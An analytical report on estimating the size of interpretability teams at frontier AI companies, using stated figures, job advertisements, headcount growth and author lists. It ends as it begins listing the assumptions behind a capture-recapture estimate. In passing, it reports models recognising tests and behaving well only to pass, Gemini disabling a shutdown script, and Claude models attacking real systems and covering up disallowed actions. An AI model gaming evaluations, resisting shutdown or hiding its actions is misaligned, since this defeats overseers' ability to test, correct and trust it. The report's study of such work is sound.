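# Estimating the size of interpretability teams at frontier AI companies from public evidence

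## What counts as an interpretability team

Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model. A large language model such as Claude or Gemini is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Training sets billions of numbers called weights, and each time the model runs, it uses those weights to compute further numbers, called activations, at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the weights and activations are doing, or to put them to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond watching what they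 output. The survey treats mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, as one approach within the field.

One example of interpretability work comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers could not have corrected for this by reading the model's answers alone. They found the pattern in its activations that went with "this is a test" and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

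Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the main frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models), all employ interpretability researchers but rarely say how many. A funder deciding whether to pay for another academic group wants to know how many people already work on the subject. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one branch of the subject has 100 to 200 full-time workers. This presumably includes company staff, since the entry names Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Job seekers would like to know how many of those researchers work at companies.

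Critics of how the companies set their priorities also need to know how much the companies put into interpretability. Herd (2024), in *Anthropic announces interpretability advances. How much does this advance alignment?*, wrote that the vast bulk of alignment funding seemed to him to be going to interpretability, but he gave no figure. A critic who suspects the opposite, that a company talks about interpretability more than it staffs it, needs the same information.

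None of the three companies is known to publish that number regularly. Anthropic's page for its interpretability team lists 35 articles but gives no headcount. Anthropic once gave the size of the team as 18, and The Decoder, in *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, reported around 30 people for a different unit, the Anthropic Institute. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company has filed an S-1, the registration document for a public share offering, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 is the most likely place for a more formal figure, though such documents normally give the total workforce and seldom the size of one research group. It is worth checking before repeating that Anthropic publishes no such figure.

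### Three numbers for one company

The size of an interpretability team can mean any of three quantities. The simplest is the headcount of the named team, which is the number of employees the company assigns to a group called interpretability on a given date. Someone inside the company knows this number exactly.

Interpretability effort is all the staff time a company spends on interpretability, whichever teams those staff are on. It is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on it count as one FTE. Probably no company knows its own effort exactly, because measuring it would require timesheets and agreement on which hours count.

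Outsiders see neither of these directly. They see a list of contributors, the names on a company's interpretability papers and posts over some period. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into readable text. It lists 20 authors and gives only "Anthropic" as an affiliation, so a reader cannot tell who belongs to the interpretability team and who joined from another group for the project. Some contributors are not on the staff. The one new item in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin of the Anthropic interpretability team, is a project that Kola Ayonrinde led in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Such fellows are outside contributors, as are mentored scholars and academics who co-write a company's paper. Other contributors have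 two affiliations. Belinda Li, who worked on the survey by Barez and colleagues, lists both MIT and Anthropic. Whether Li should count fully, partly or not at all toward Anthropic's total depends on an arrangement that an affiliation line does not describe.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will embed its own researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals. Because these researchers won't be OpenAI staff, they won't add to the company's named interpretability team or to the staff time it spends on interpretability, but they may add several names to its next author list.

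Northlake, an invented company, assigns 20 people to a team called interpretability. Sixteen of them work only on model internals. The other four split their time equally between internals and reading transcripts of odd behaviour, which doesn't require access to internals. The team supplies 18 full-time equivalents (FTE) of interpretability work. Elsewhere in the company, ten alignment researchers spend 30% of their time studying activations (3 FTE), six safeguards engineers spend half their time running classifiers on the live product's activations (3 FTE), and two infrastructure engineers work full time on the tools the others use (2 FTE). The bylines on Northlake's interpretability papers from the past year list 17 team members, 12 of the 18 contributors from other teams, nine fellows, five academics and two people who have since left.

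| Quantity | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named team | 16 + 4 | 20 people |
| Interpretability effort | 18 + 3 + 3 + 2 | 26 FTE |
| Contributors over a year | 17 + 12 + 9 + 5 + 2 | 45 names |

All of these figures are correct, but someone who took the 45 names as the size of the team would overestimate it by a factor of more than two, and would still miss three team members who did not publish. The effort figure also depends on which work is counted. An analyst who treats running a classifier in a product as engineering, and tooling as support, will leave out 5 FTE and arrive at 21. One who counts everything the named team does, including transcripts, will arrive at 28. The definition alone therefore produces a range of 21 to 28 FTE, even with complete information about the company.

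The right number depends on who needs it. A job seeker needs the size of the named team, because that is where the vacancies and managers are. A funder, or anyone estimating spending, needs effort measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), which also makes it possible to compare a company with a university group. Effort has the least direct evidence, because companies that disclose a number give the size of the named team, and papers list contributors.

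### Where the boundary runs

Northlake had tidy job descriptions. Real ones are harder to sort.

In 2025 Google DeepMind set out to hire for "applied interpretability", a new subteam of Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team that would use model internals to make production models safer. The advertisement gives probing as a leading example of the techniques. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for instance to flag conversations in which a user is seeking help with a cyberattack. Most definitions of interpretability require translating a model's workings into terms a person could understand, which a probe does not do. The recruiters anticipated this objection and replied that they did not want to confine themselves to "interpretability-according-to-some-definition" and were content with anything that uses a model's weights and activations.

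By the test in that reply, work counts if it touches a model's internals. This matches the broad definition at the start of this section, research that explains or uses what happens inside a model. The test settles whether probing counts, but not how to count the hours. Google DeepMind expected the new hire to spend half the time on novel research and half on implementing existing methods, and the subteam was initially to consist of that hire and its leader, Arthur Conmy. If both split their time that way, they supply one FTE of research, or two if implementation counts. The plan also had them working with Frontier Safety, which is responsible for the company's safeguards against dangerous capabilities, and with Gemini Safety. Conmy and Gemini Safety had already solved infrastructure problems so that work on internals could run in the production code. Members of the two teams who worked on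 these joint projects were also contributing to interpretability, under different job titles.

OpenAI sometimes uses the word "interpretability" for research on model outputs. It advertises a post in its Alignment team, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, to study whether a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers, stays informative enough for people or other models to catch misbehaviour in it. Written reasoning is an output, so the post falls outside interpretability on the internals test. But in the same advertisement OpenAI mentions "chain-of-thought interpretability experience", invites applicants from broader interpretability, and says the team cares about any form of monitorability and about auditing methods generally. An analyst who searches job titles and descriptions for the keyword will therefore count this post, while one who applies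 the internals test will exclude it and may miss some hours the successful applicant spends on activations. The internals test still seems the better rule, mainly because analysts can apply it in the same way at all three companies, whereas each company uses the word differently.

At Anthropic, two teams have a claim to the same piece of work. The company's *Alignment* page lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models took unwanted actions against real systems, among the Alignment team's work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the same assessment as an example of investigations in which the interpretability team has invested significantly. Both teams may have contributed, but anyone who assigns publications to teams by the page they appear on will credit the assessment entirely to Alignment.

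Teams can also overlap. According to The Decoder, the Anthropic Institute drew its roughly 30 people from the Frontier Red Team, the Societal Impacts team and the economics researchers, but Anthropic still presents those three as separate teams. Adding up team sizes at a company organised this way would count some people twice.

### Two changes of direction

The two best-documented groups also changed what they work on between late 2025 and late 2026, so counts from the start and end of that period cover different jobs under the same name.

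On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in a post signed by eight people that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into components that a person can hopefully recognise. The team judged them by how accurately the components could be recombined into the original activations, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they learned little from that measure. On practical tasks, the technique was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for but disappointing when the researcher already knew which concept to detect. The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a problem that matters for the safe arrival of very capable AI, find a proxy task on today's models, and use the simplest method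 that works.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. To find out why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's chain of thought and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence, found that the model then always complied, and ended the investigation. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that accompanied the announcement, Nanda (2025) said that the team chooses work by the comparative advantage of interpretability researchers, which includes investigating a model's behaviour in depth, with or without access to its mechanisms. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability but "something broader", and that they do not much care what their team is called.

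That indifference is reasonable for their purposes, but it matters a good deal for a count. The announcement did not change the named team's headcount. Under the internals test, however, the team's effort fell by the share of its time that goes to projects like the shutdown study, which outsiders do not know. If that share were a quarter, a team of 12 would supply 9 FTE. Contributor lists may also be less complete, because a paper on prompts and transcripts may never use the search term. Estimates for the whole field change as well. Shallow Review lists the Google DeepMind post among the critiques of reverse engineering, and a strict compiler would have to remove the team's staff from the 100 to 200 FTE for that agenda, even though none of them had changed jobs. December 2025 is not a clean dividing line either, because the team described the pivot as the work of the past year, and Google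 DeepMind had already called applied interpretability a departure from the team's usual approach in the earlier advertisement.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026. Its main long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team's priorities shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science of how models think and generalise.

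Monitoring is one of the two practical priorities. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than its predecessors at solving problems without verbalising the reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought gives monitors less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes a poorer guide, checking activations becomes more urgent. The other priority is investigating misbehaviour after the fact. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and the explanation often depends on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

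The effect on a count is less one-sided than at Google DeepMind. Monitoring activations clearly passes the internals test, and a monitor that runs during training or in a product needs engineers from outside the interpretability team to build and maintain it, so effort spreads beyond the named team. Newer tools also spread it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and because it describes activations in ordinary sentences, an alignment researcher can use it without years of interpretability training. Investigations have the opposite effect, because part of the work is reading logs and writing public explanations, and those hours don't count as interpretability effort even when a team member does the work.

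Counting only the named team at Anthropic is more likely to understate the company's interpretability effort than to overstate it, and the gap has probably widened over 2026. An overstatement is more plausible at Google DeepMind, because the team there is willing to do work that doesn't involve model internals. But that team also helps other teams build probes, and a count of its own members leaves out those teams' work. An analyst who estimates the ratio of interpretability effort to team headcount at one company should therefore not apply it to the other.

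## What companies state and advertise

A dated figure from the company is the best evidence an outsider can get of a team's size, because the company can check it against its own staff list. Very few such figures exist for interpretability teams. The most useful one dates from June 2024 and appears in the FAQ at the bottom of an Anthropic recruitment post.

### The published figures

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (13 June 2024), a post for engineers who might want a job, gave the size of the company's interpretability team as 18 and said it wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two team managers. Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability. The team had recently applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger than the one it had studied the year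 before, and much of the new difficulty was practical. Even for the smaller model, shuffling the 100 terabytes of activations before training had come to take days.

The 18 are members of the named team, but Anthropic did not say whether they include visiting researchers or people who split their time with another group. In the same post it described the borders between its teams as porous, so the figure doesn't measure the company's total interpretability effort. The team had members in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London, with the largest group in San Francisco. A search limited to the Bay Area would have missed at least four of the 18.

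Google DeepMind's closest equivalent covers a much larger group. In August 2024 the company's AGI safety team, which works on severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), published a summary of its research. A reader asked in the comments how large the AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety teams now were. Google DeepMind answered that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries.

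Interpretability accounts for only part of the 30 to 50 people, who also include Frontier Safety. Google DeepMind said in a hiring post that AGI Alignment covers both mechanistic interpretability and amplified oversight, which is research on helping people supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team therefore had well under 50 members in August 2024, but this is a loose upper bound. The width of the range is more informative. Whoever answered the question presumably knew the people involved and still gave an upper figure two-thirds above the lower one, so an outsider is unlikely to produce a more precise estimate.

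The only known figure for interpretability alone at Google DeepMind is the two people planned for its applied subteam in early 2025. The subteam had one member until someone accepted the second job. Google DeepMind told applicants that the new hire would report formally to Nanda, so an analyst should not add these two people to the total for his team.

OpenAI is not known to have published any figure for its interpretability team.

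| Company | Date | Words used | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 June 2024 | "There are currently 18 members of the Interpretability team" | The named team, in five cities |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible" | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety together; interpretability is one part |
| Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | "Initially, the team would just be you and Arthur" | The applied subteam, including a vacancy |
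| OpenAI | None known | None known | None known |

No later figure is known for Anthropic's team either, although the company has continued to describe it as growing. Newer figures might be found in long interviews, such as the one Nanda gave Wiblin, or in the Google DeepMind safety team's first major update in nearly two years, Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. People often mention the size of their own team in passing. A podcast remark counts as a stated size if it has a date and the speaker makes clear who is included.

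### What a job advertisement shows

Even without a headcount, an outsider can learn a fair amount about a team from its job advertisements. A company has good reason to describe a job accurately, because a new employee will soon notice if it didn't.

Job advertisements matter most for OpenAI, because so little else is public. A copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability* was on the job site Refer Me in June 2026. In it, OpenAI describes an interpretability team that studies the internal representations of neural networks and wants to use them to make powerful AI safer. The job is listed in San Francisco, in the Safety Systems department, at $310,000 to $460,000 a year. This third-party copy could contain mistakes, but a separate source confirms that the team exists. In *Dan Mossing*, a profile on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers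 with mentors, Mossing writes that he leads interpretability at OpenAI. Neither page gives the team's size.

An advertisement for a manager can give more detail, because candidates need to know what they would manage. In a copy of its *Team Manager, Interpretability* advertisement from April 2024, Anthropic mentioned three subteams. It wrote that each subteam needed engineering, research, project management and people management, and that leading all four was too much for one person once a team grew. It therefore preferred to pair a technical lead with a manager.

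Two months later the company gave the team's size as 18, an average of six people per subteam if there were still three subteams and everyone belonged to one. From the advertisement alone, someone could have assumed four to ten people per subteam and estimated a total of 12 to 30. That range contains the right answer, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed subteam size. Google DeepMind's applied subteam was to begin with two people, so even four is not a safe minimum. With a minimum of two, the range becomes 6 to 30.

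Advertisements also show where a team is hiring. In April 2024 Anthropic preferred to hire managers in San Francisco but would consider Boston, New York, Seattle and London. By January 2026, according to a copy of its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement, the job was in San Francisco and only exceptional candidates could work remotely. New members since then are probably more concentrated there than the original 18 were, though people who joined earlier in other cities may well have stayed.

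The scientist notice is also evidence of interpretability work outside the named team. In it, Anthropic says the interpretability team often collaborates with the Alignment Science and Societal Impacts teams. The team also works on a project called Interpretability Architectures with Pretraining, the group responsible for the first and largest stage of training a model. Anthropic does not state in the notice how many people from Pretraining take part or how much of their time the project takes.

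At Anthropic, at least, an analyst should count both research scientists and engineers, because their work overlaps. Anthropic tells applicants for the scientist job that every member of the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets results. In June 2024, it similarly described members switching back and forth between research and engineering.

### Why advertisements do not give a headcount

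The number of interpretability jobs a company advertises has very little to do with the number of people who join. If a team had 18 members in June 2024, adding the jobs advertised since then would not give a reliable estimate of its current size.

The number of job notices can be lower or higher than the number of hires. In its scientist notice, Anthropic is looking for "researchers and engineers" and gives no limit, so that one notice could lead to many hires. When Google DeepMind recruited for applied interpretability, it directed engineers to one application form and scientists to another, and used the same two forms for other openings in AGI Safety and Gemini Safety. Counting the forms would have suggested two interpretability jobs, but the subteam was initially to gain one person, and the forms could also bring in staff for other teams.

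Some job notices stay open more or less permanently. Anthropic's scientist notice had the same job number in January and March 2026, though the advertised pay rose from $315,000–$560,000 to $350,000–$850,000. The description changed much less, and still presented the team's work on Claude Haiku 3.5, published in March 2025, as its most recent. The page would have looked the same whether Anthropic had hired nobody or a dozen people through it during those months.

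A company can post a job notice without having a vacancy. A January 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* notice lists responsibilities and a salary of $340,000 to $425,000. At the top, however, Anthropic marks it as an expression of interest and explains that the team has no open manager positions, though it is "actively growing" the number of research engineers and scientists. The team may have filled its management posts and been adding people beneath them, or it may have decided to operate with fewer managers.

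Job sites add to the error by copying notices and keeping the copies. The site Standout still listed Anthropic's manager notice in May 2026, even though Anthropic had stated in it that there was no post. Another site, Simplify, had two nearly identical listings for the earlier manager's job, one in October 2024 and one in November. In the October copy, Anthropic includes its May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet among the team's notable publications. The November copy has an older passage, in which Anthropic is still scaling the same technique to larger models, as it was in April. The listings alone don't show whether these were the two manager posts that Anthropic wanted to fill in June, one post that the site listed twice, or a post that someone had already taken.

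Northlake, the invented company, shows how the errors combine. Its interpretability team starts the year with 20 people. It hires five research scientists through one notice that stays up all year and three research engineers through another. A third notice, for managers, only invites expressions of interest and leads to no hires. Two alignment researchers transfer to the team without any advertisement, and four members leave. The team ends the year with 20 + 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 26 people. An outsider who starts from 20 and adds one person for each notice on Northlake's website gets 23. Another, who adds one for each of the seven copies of those notices on job sites, gets 27. The second method is worse but happens to give a closer estimate, and neither outsider could tell that from the public evidence.

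An analyst can avoid duplicates by counting distinct job numbers instead of listings, and can roughly date a copy of a listing by the newest paper it mentions. The analyst still has to estimate how many hires resulted from the listings.

### Adding hires and subtracting leavers

The arithmetic that connects a team's size in one year to its size in the next is simple:

size next year = size now + hires − leavers

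Hires and leavers here have to include people who transfer between the team and other parts of the company. According to Anthropic's June 2024 post, the team had 18 members and the company wanted seven more. If it filled every position and nobody left, the team would grow by 39%, to 25.

Both conditions are doubtful. Companies often fail to fill senior posts, and in a year some members of a team of 18 will probably leave. In the other direction, Anthropic wrote "at least" five engineers, and its post also pointed readers to several other open roles on the team. Modest changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

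| What happens after June 2024 | Hires | Leavers | New size | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fills the seven posts and nobody leaves | 7 | 0 | 25 | 39% |
| Anthropic fills the seven posts and two people leave | 7 | 2 | 23 | 28% |
| Anthropic fills four of the posts and two people leave | 4 | 2 | 20 | 11% |
| Anthropic hires well beyond its minimum and two people leave | 12 | 2 | 28 | 56% |

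Only the first row comes from Anthropic's figures; the others are illustrations. Treating any of these figures as one year's growth is a further assumption, because the company set no deadline. If it filled the seven posts by December 2024 and seven more by June 2025, the team would have had 32 members by then, before subtracting anyone who left.

Companies advertise planned hires and mention them in interviews, but they seldom announce departures. An analyst who uses only what the company publishes will therefore tend to count hires without subtracting departures. The resulting estimate is too high, and the error grows each year the analyst repeats the calculation.

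A growth rate that the company has measured avoids this problem because it already accounts for departures. In August 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its AGI safety teams had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far in the current one. The teams therefore almost doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). Dividing the range of 30 to 50 by 1.90 gives 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Google DeepMind warned that its rates depended on one arbitrary boundary for the teams, though it expected other boundaries to give similar results. Whether interpretability grew as fast as the rest of the safety work is unknown.

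### How quickly a stated size goes out of date

The figure of 18 is no longer useful because Anthropic has grown enormously. The Information reported in late 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees since the start of that year. Anthropic published official figures in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026 and has since amended. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), a report on the filing, puts the workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024. By 30 September 2026 it was about 5,300, an increase of about 170% in a year according to *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026).

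Observer (2026) put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, without naming a source. That is plausible given the prospectus. If 5,300 is 170% more than a year earlier, Anthropic had about 1,960 employees at the end of September 2025, and it could have reached 2,300 three months later. Observer also said the company had more than doubled in size from "just months earlier". That seems wrong, because it would mean Anthropic had fewer than 1,150 employees at a time when it probably had far more.

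| Company | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes, from the prospectus |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | Roughly 2,300 | Observer |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Financial Express, from the prospectus |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
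| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | 5,000 to 10,000 | Refer Me's copy of OpenAI's advertisement |

Anthropic's workforce doubled about every eight months between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its size in June 2024, when Anthropic published the figure of 18 for its interpretability team, has to be interpolated. Steady percentage growth from 300 employees at the end of 2023 to 940 a year later would put it at about 530. By September 2026 the company had ten times as many employees. The June 2024 figure is compatible with an interpretability team of about 38 by then, if the team grew by 39% a year, and with one of about 180, if it grew as fast as the company.

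Anthropic's interpretability team may not have grown as fast as the company. Anthropic roughly tripled its workforce during 2024, and halfway through that year it was advertising for seven people to join a team of 18. Even with a few more hires than planned, the team would have become a smaller part of the company. But that was more than two years ago, and Anthropic's priorities may have changed since.

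The prospectus is still worth checking for a breakdown of staff by function, which journalists interested in revenue per employee had no reason to report. Such a breakdown would be stronger evidence than an answer in a recruitment post, because companies are legally liable for misstatements in a prospectus. Even a count of all research staff would give a tighter upper limit on the size of the interpretability team than the 5,300 figure does.

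OpenAI's growth is harder to follow. The Information's figures show that its headcount rose from 375 to 770 in 2023. Refer Me lists 5,000 to 10,000 employees, which would be 6.5 to 13 times 770, but the page may be out of date because it puts annual revenue at $4.9 billion or more, while Observer reported that revenue was running at $25 billion a year by April 2026. Even a better headcount would not help much, because an analyst has no stated size for the interpretability team to update.

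UK law requires Google DeepMind's British company to file annual accounts with Companies House, the UK's register of companies, and to state in them the average number of people it employed during the year. Larger companies must also divide that number into categories, but the directors choose the categories, which are usually broad.

These accounts show the size of the British company but are a poor guide to the size of Google DeepMind as a whole. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, and the British company's employee count excludes people on an American payroll. The count is also an average for the year, which understates the year-end number if the company is growing, and a private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file. An analyst can use the accounts to see how fast the London side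 is expanding, as long as the change wasn't caused by staff transfers between Google companies.

The growth rates Google DeepMind gave for its own safety teams are more useful for judging how quickly a figure there goes out of date. At the pace of 2023 and early 2024, those teams were doubling about every 21 months, so a team would be a little over twice its size two years earlier. An Anthropic team that grew as fast as the company did between the end of 2024 and September 2026 would be about seven times its size two years earlier.

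## Author lists and paper counts

No size is known for Anthropic's interpretability team after June 2024, or for OpenAI's at any date, but papers from both companies list their authors. These lists are public and dated, and Anthropic's often have 20 or more names. Anthropic published an interpretability paper with 26 authors about three weeks before it gave the team's size as 18, so outsiders can test how well author lists predict team size.

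### From bylines to a headcount

The method has five steps:

1. Collect every interpretability paper and research post that the company published over 12 months.
2. List the authors and merge different spellings of the same name.
3. Remove outside contributors.
4. Remove employees who belong to other teams.
5. Count the names that remain.

Counting authors over twelve months is a compromise, because a shorter period misses people whose projects haven't finished and a longer one includes more people who have left.

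An analyst first needs a rule for deciding which papers belong to a company. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) included a paper if the company had published it on its own website or if the first author gave the company as an affiliation. That rule excludes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey whose first author worked at the research organisation Apollo Research, although Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu of Anthropic and Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote it. Without the rule, an analyst would add the survey's many university and non-profit authors to both companies' lists and then have to remove them.

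The analyst also has to decide what counts as a paper, because researchers publish much of this work in short notes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey described their project, an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers, in Anthropic's October 2026 bulletin. The same project also has a longer account on the forum LessWrong, a code release and an online demonstration. Including each of these would inflate a count of papers but not a count of people, since the second step merges duplicate names. Searching by team name is also unreliable, because Google DeepMind's group has published informal updates both as the mechanistic interpretability team and as the Language Model Interpretability team.

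Merging variants of the same person's name is tedious but necessary. One Anthropic researcher appears as Nicholas L Turner on one paper and Nick Turner in a citation of another, and Google DeepMind's Sen Rajamanoharan also appears as Senthooran Rajamanoharan. A script that matches names exactly would count each of them twice.

The third and fourth steps cause most of the error. Affiliations help to identify outside contributors, but they can mislead. A footnote in the survey by Sharkey and colleagues reads "Work done prior to joining Anthropic". A single affiliation for that author would omit either where they did the work or where they went next. Affiliations are even less useful for separating one team from another.

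### A test with a known answer

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published on 21 May 2024, reported Anthropic's application of sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. All 26 authors share the affiliation "Anthropic". The interpretability team had 18 members three weeks later, so at least eight authors almost certainly came from other teams, and more did if any team members were not authors. Using the author count as the team's size would have overestimated it by 44%.

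The paper's contribution statement is the natural place to look for the eight extra people. Such statements record who did what, which helps to identify someone who joined only for a single evaluation, but they don't always show which team a person belongs to. An engineer credited with training infrastructure might belong to the interpretability team or to a group that serves the whole company.

An author's other papers are also an imperfect guide to which team they were on. Monte MacDiarmid and Adam Jermyn both co-wrote the May 2024 paper and Anthropic's January 2024 paper on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. MacDiarmid was also first author of a follow-up on catching sleeper agents and was probably on an alignment team. Jermyn had co-written Anthropic's previous main paper on sparse autoencoders and at least one of the interpretability team's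 research notes, so he was probably on that team. Excluding everyone who had written an alignment paper would have removed both of them.

Looking for names that recur works better. The previous main paper, from October 2023, had 25 authors, 12 of whom are also on the May 2024 paper. The team also published short notes on work in progress, such as one on scaling laws in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), its publication site. Four notes from January to April 2024, including that one, have ten authors between them, all of whom are on the May paper. The notes probably have a smaller share of authors from outside the team, because people on loan from another team have less reason to write up a minor result for the interpretability team.

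| Who counts as a member | Names | Compared with the stated 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who signed either main paper | 39 | 117% too high |
| Anyone who signed the May 2024 paper | 26 | 44% too high |
| Anyone who signed both main papers | 12 | 33% too low |
| Anyone who signed both main papers, or the May paper and a note | 15 | 17% too low |

The last rule comes closest, but someone who tries four rules on one known case will usually find one that fits. The 15 names may also include a few people from other teams. If so, the rule missed more than three members, and the people it wrongly included partly offset those it missed.

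Hiring explains some of the misses. In the same 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team wrote that it had hired ten people in 2023 and was still hiring. If all ten were still there in June 2024, at most eight of the 18 had been on the team before 2023. A rule that requires authorship of two main papers will exclude new members until they are listed on both.

### Newer bylines

Anthropic's 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, fewer than the main papers of October 2023 and May 2024, even though the company had grown from about 300 employees to several thousand. Multiplying 20 by the 2024 ratio of 18 members to 26 authors gives a team of 14. It seems unlikely that the team had shrunk, because Anthropic was still advertising for researchers and describing the team as growing.

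A more likely explanation is that a single project can use only so many contributors, however large the team is. As a team grows, it publishes more papers with different authors, so the growth shows only in a merged author list for the whole year. For Anthropic in 2026, that means combining the 20 names with those on the team's other papers and bulletins. The October bulletin adds Lindsey, who is on the staff, and Ayonrinde, whom the analyst would remove as an outside contributor. The 20-name paper alone shows only that Anthropic had at least 20 contributors that year.

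Two older author lists give a starting point for OpenAI. Its 2023 paper on using one language model to explain individual neurons in another had ten authors. Transformer Debugger, a tool for examining a model's internals that OpenAI released in 2024, had 11. Eight people are on both lists, so there are 13 people in total. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever (then chief scientist) and Jan Leike (then a head of alignment), were senior leaders with much wider responsibilities. Excluding them leaves 11.

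That is a reasonable estimate of the core group in 2023 and early 2024, but a poor guide to OpenAI's team now. Jeff Wu, who is on both OpenAI lists, was giving Anthropic as his affiliation by January 2025. Dan Mossing, who is also on both, now leads interpretability at OpenAI. An up-to-date count would have to merge the author lists from OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 papers in the same way, and Mossing's papers would be a sensible place to start.

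Callum McDougall, like Wu, has moved between the companies. He is listed as an author on Anthropic's May 2024 paper and, ten months later, on an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Adding together the three companies' author lists over two or three years will count both men twice.

### Estimating the people who did not sign

Counting author names misses team members who aren't listed on any paper. Capture–recapture is an attempt to estimate how many such people there are. Biologists use it for animals they can't count directly, such as fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch presumably contained about half the fish in the lake. For a research team, two author lists replace the two catches.

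Two publications from Google DeepMind's interpretability team have suitable author lists. Eight people signed the team's March 2025 research update (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues), or seven without Rohin Shah, who leads the company's wider safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post on the team's change of direction, has eight authors. Six people are on both lists.

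Of the eight people who signed in December, six, or 75%, had also signed in March. If the March list included 75% of the whole team, then its seven names came from a team of 7 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3 people. Analysts usually prefer Chapman's formula, a version of the same calculation that is less biased when the numbers are small:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated size of the team. For Google DeepMind the result is (7 + 1)(8 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1, which is again about 9.3.

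The two lists already contain nine different people, and the formula gives a total of about 9.3. The usual standard error is about 0.6, which makes the estimate look very precise, but that precision depends on three assumptions, none of which holds well here.

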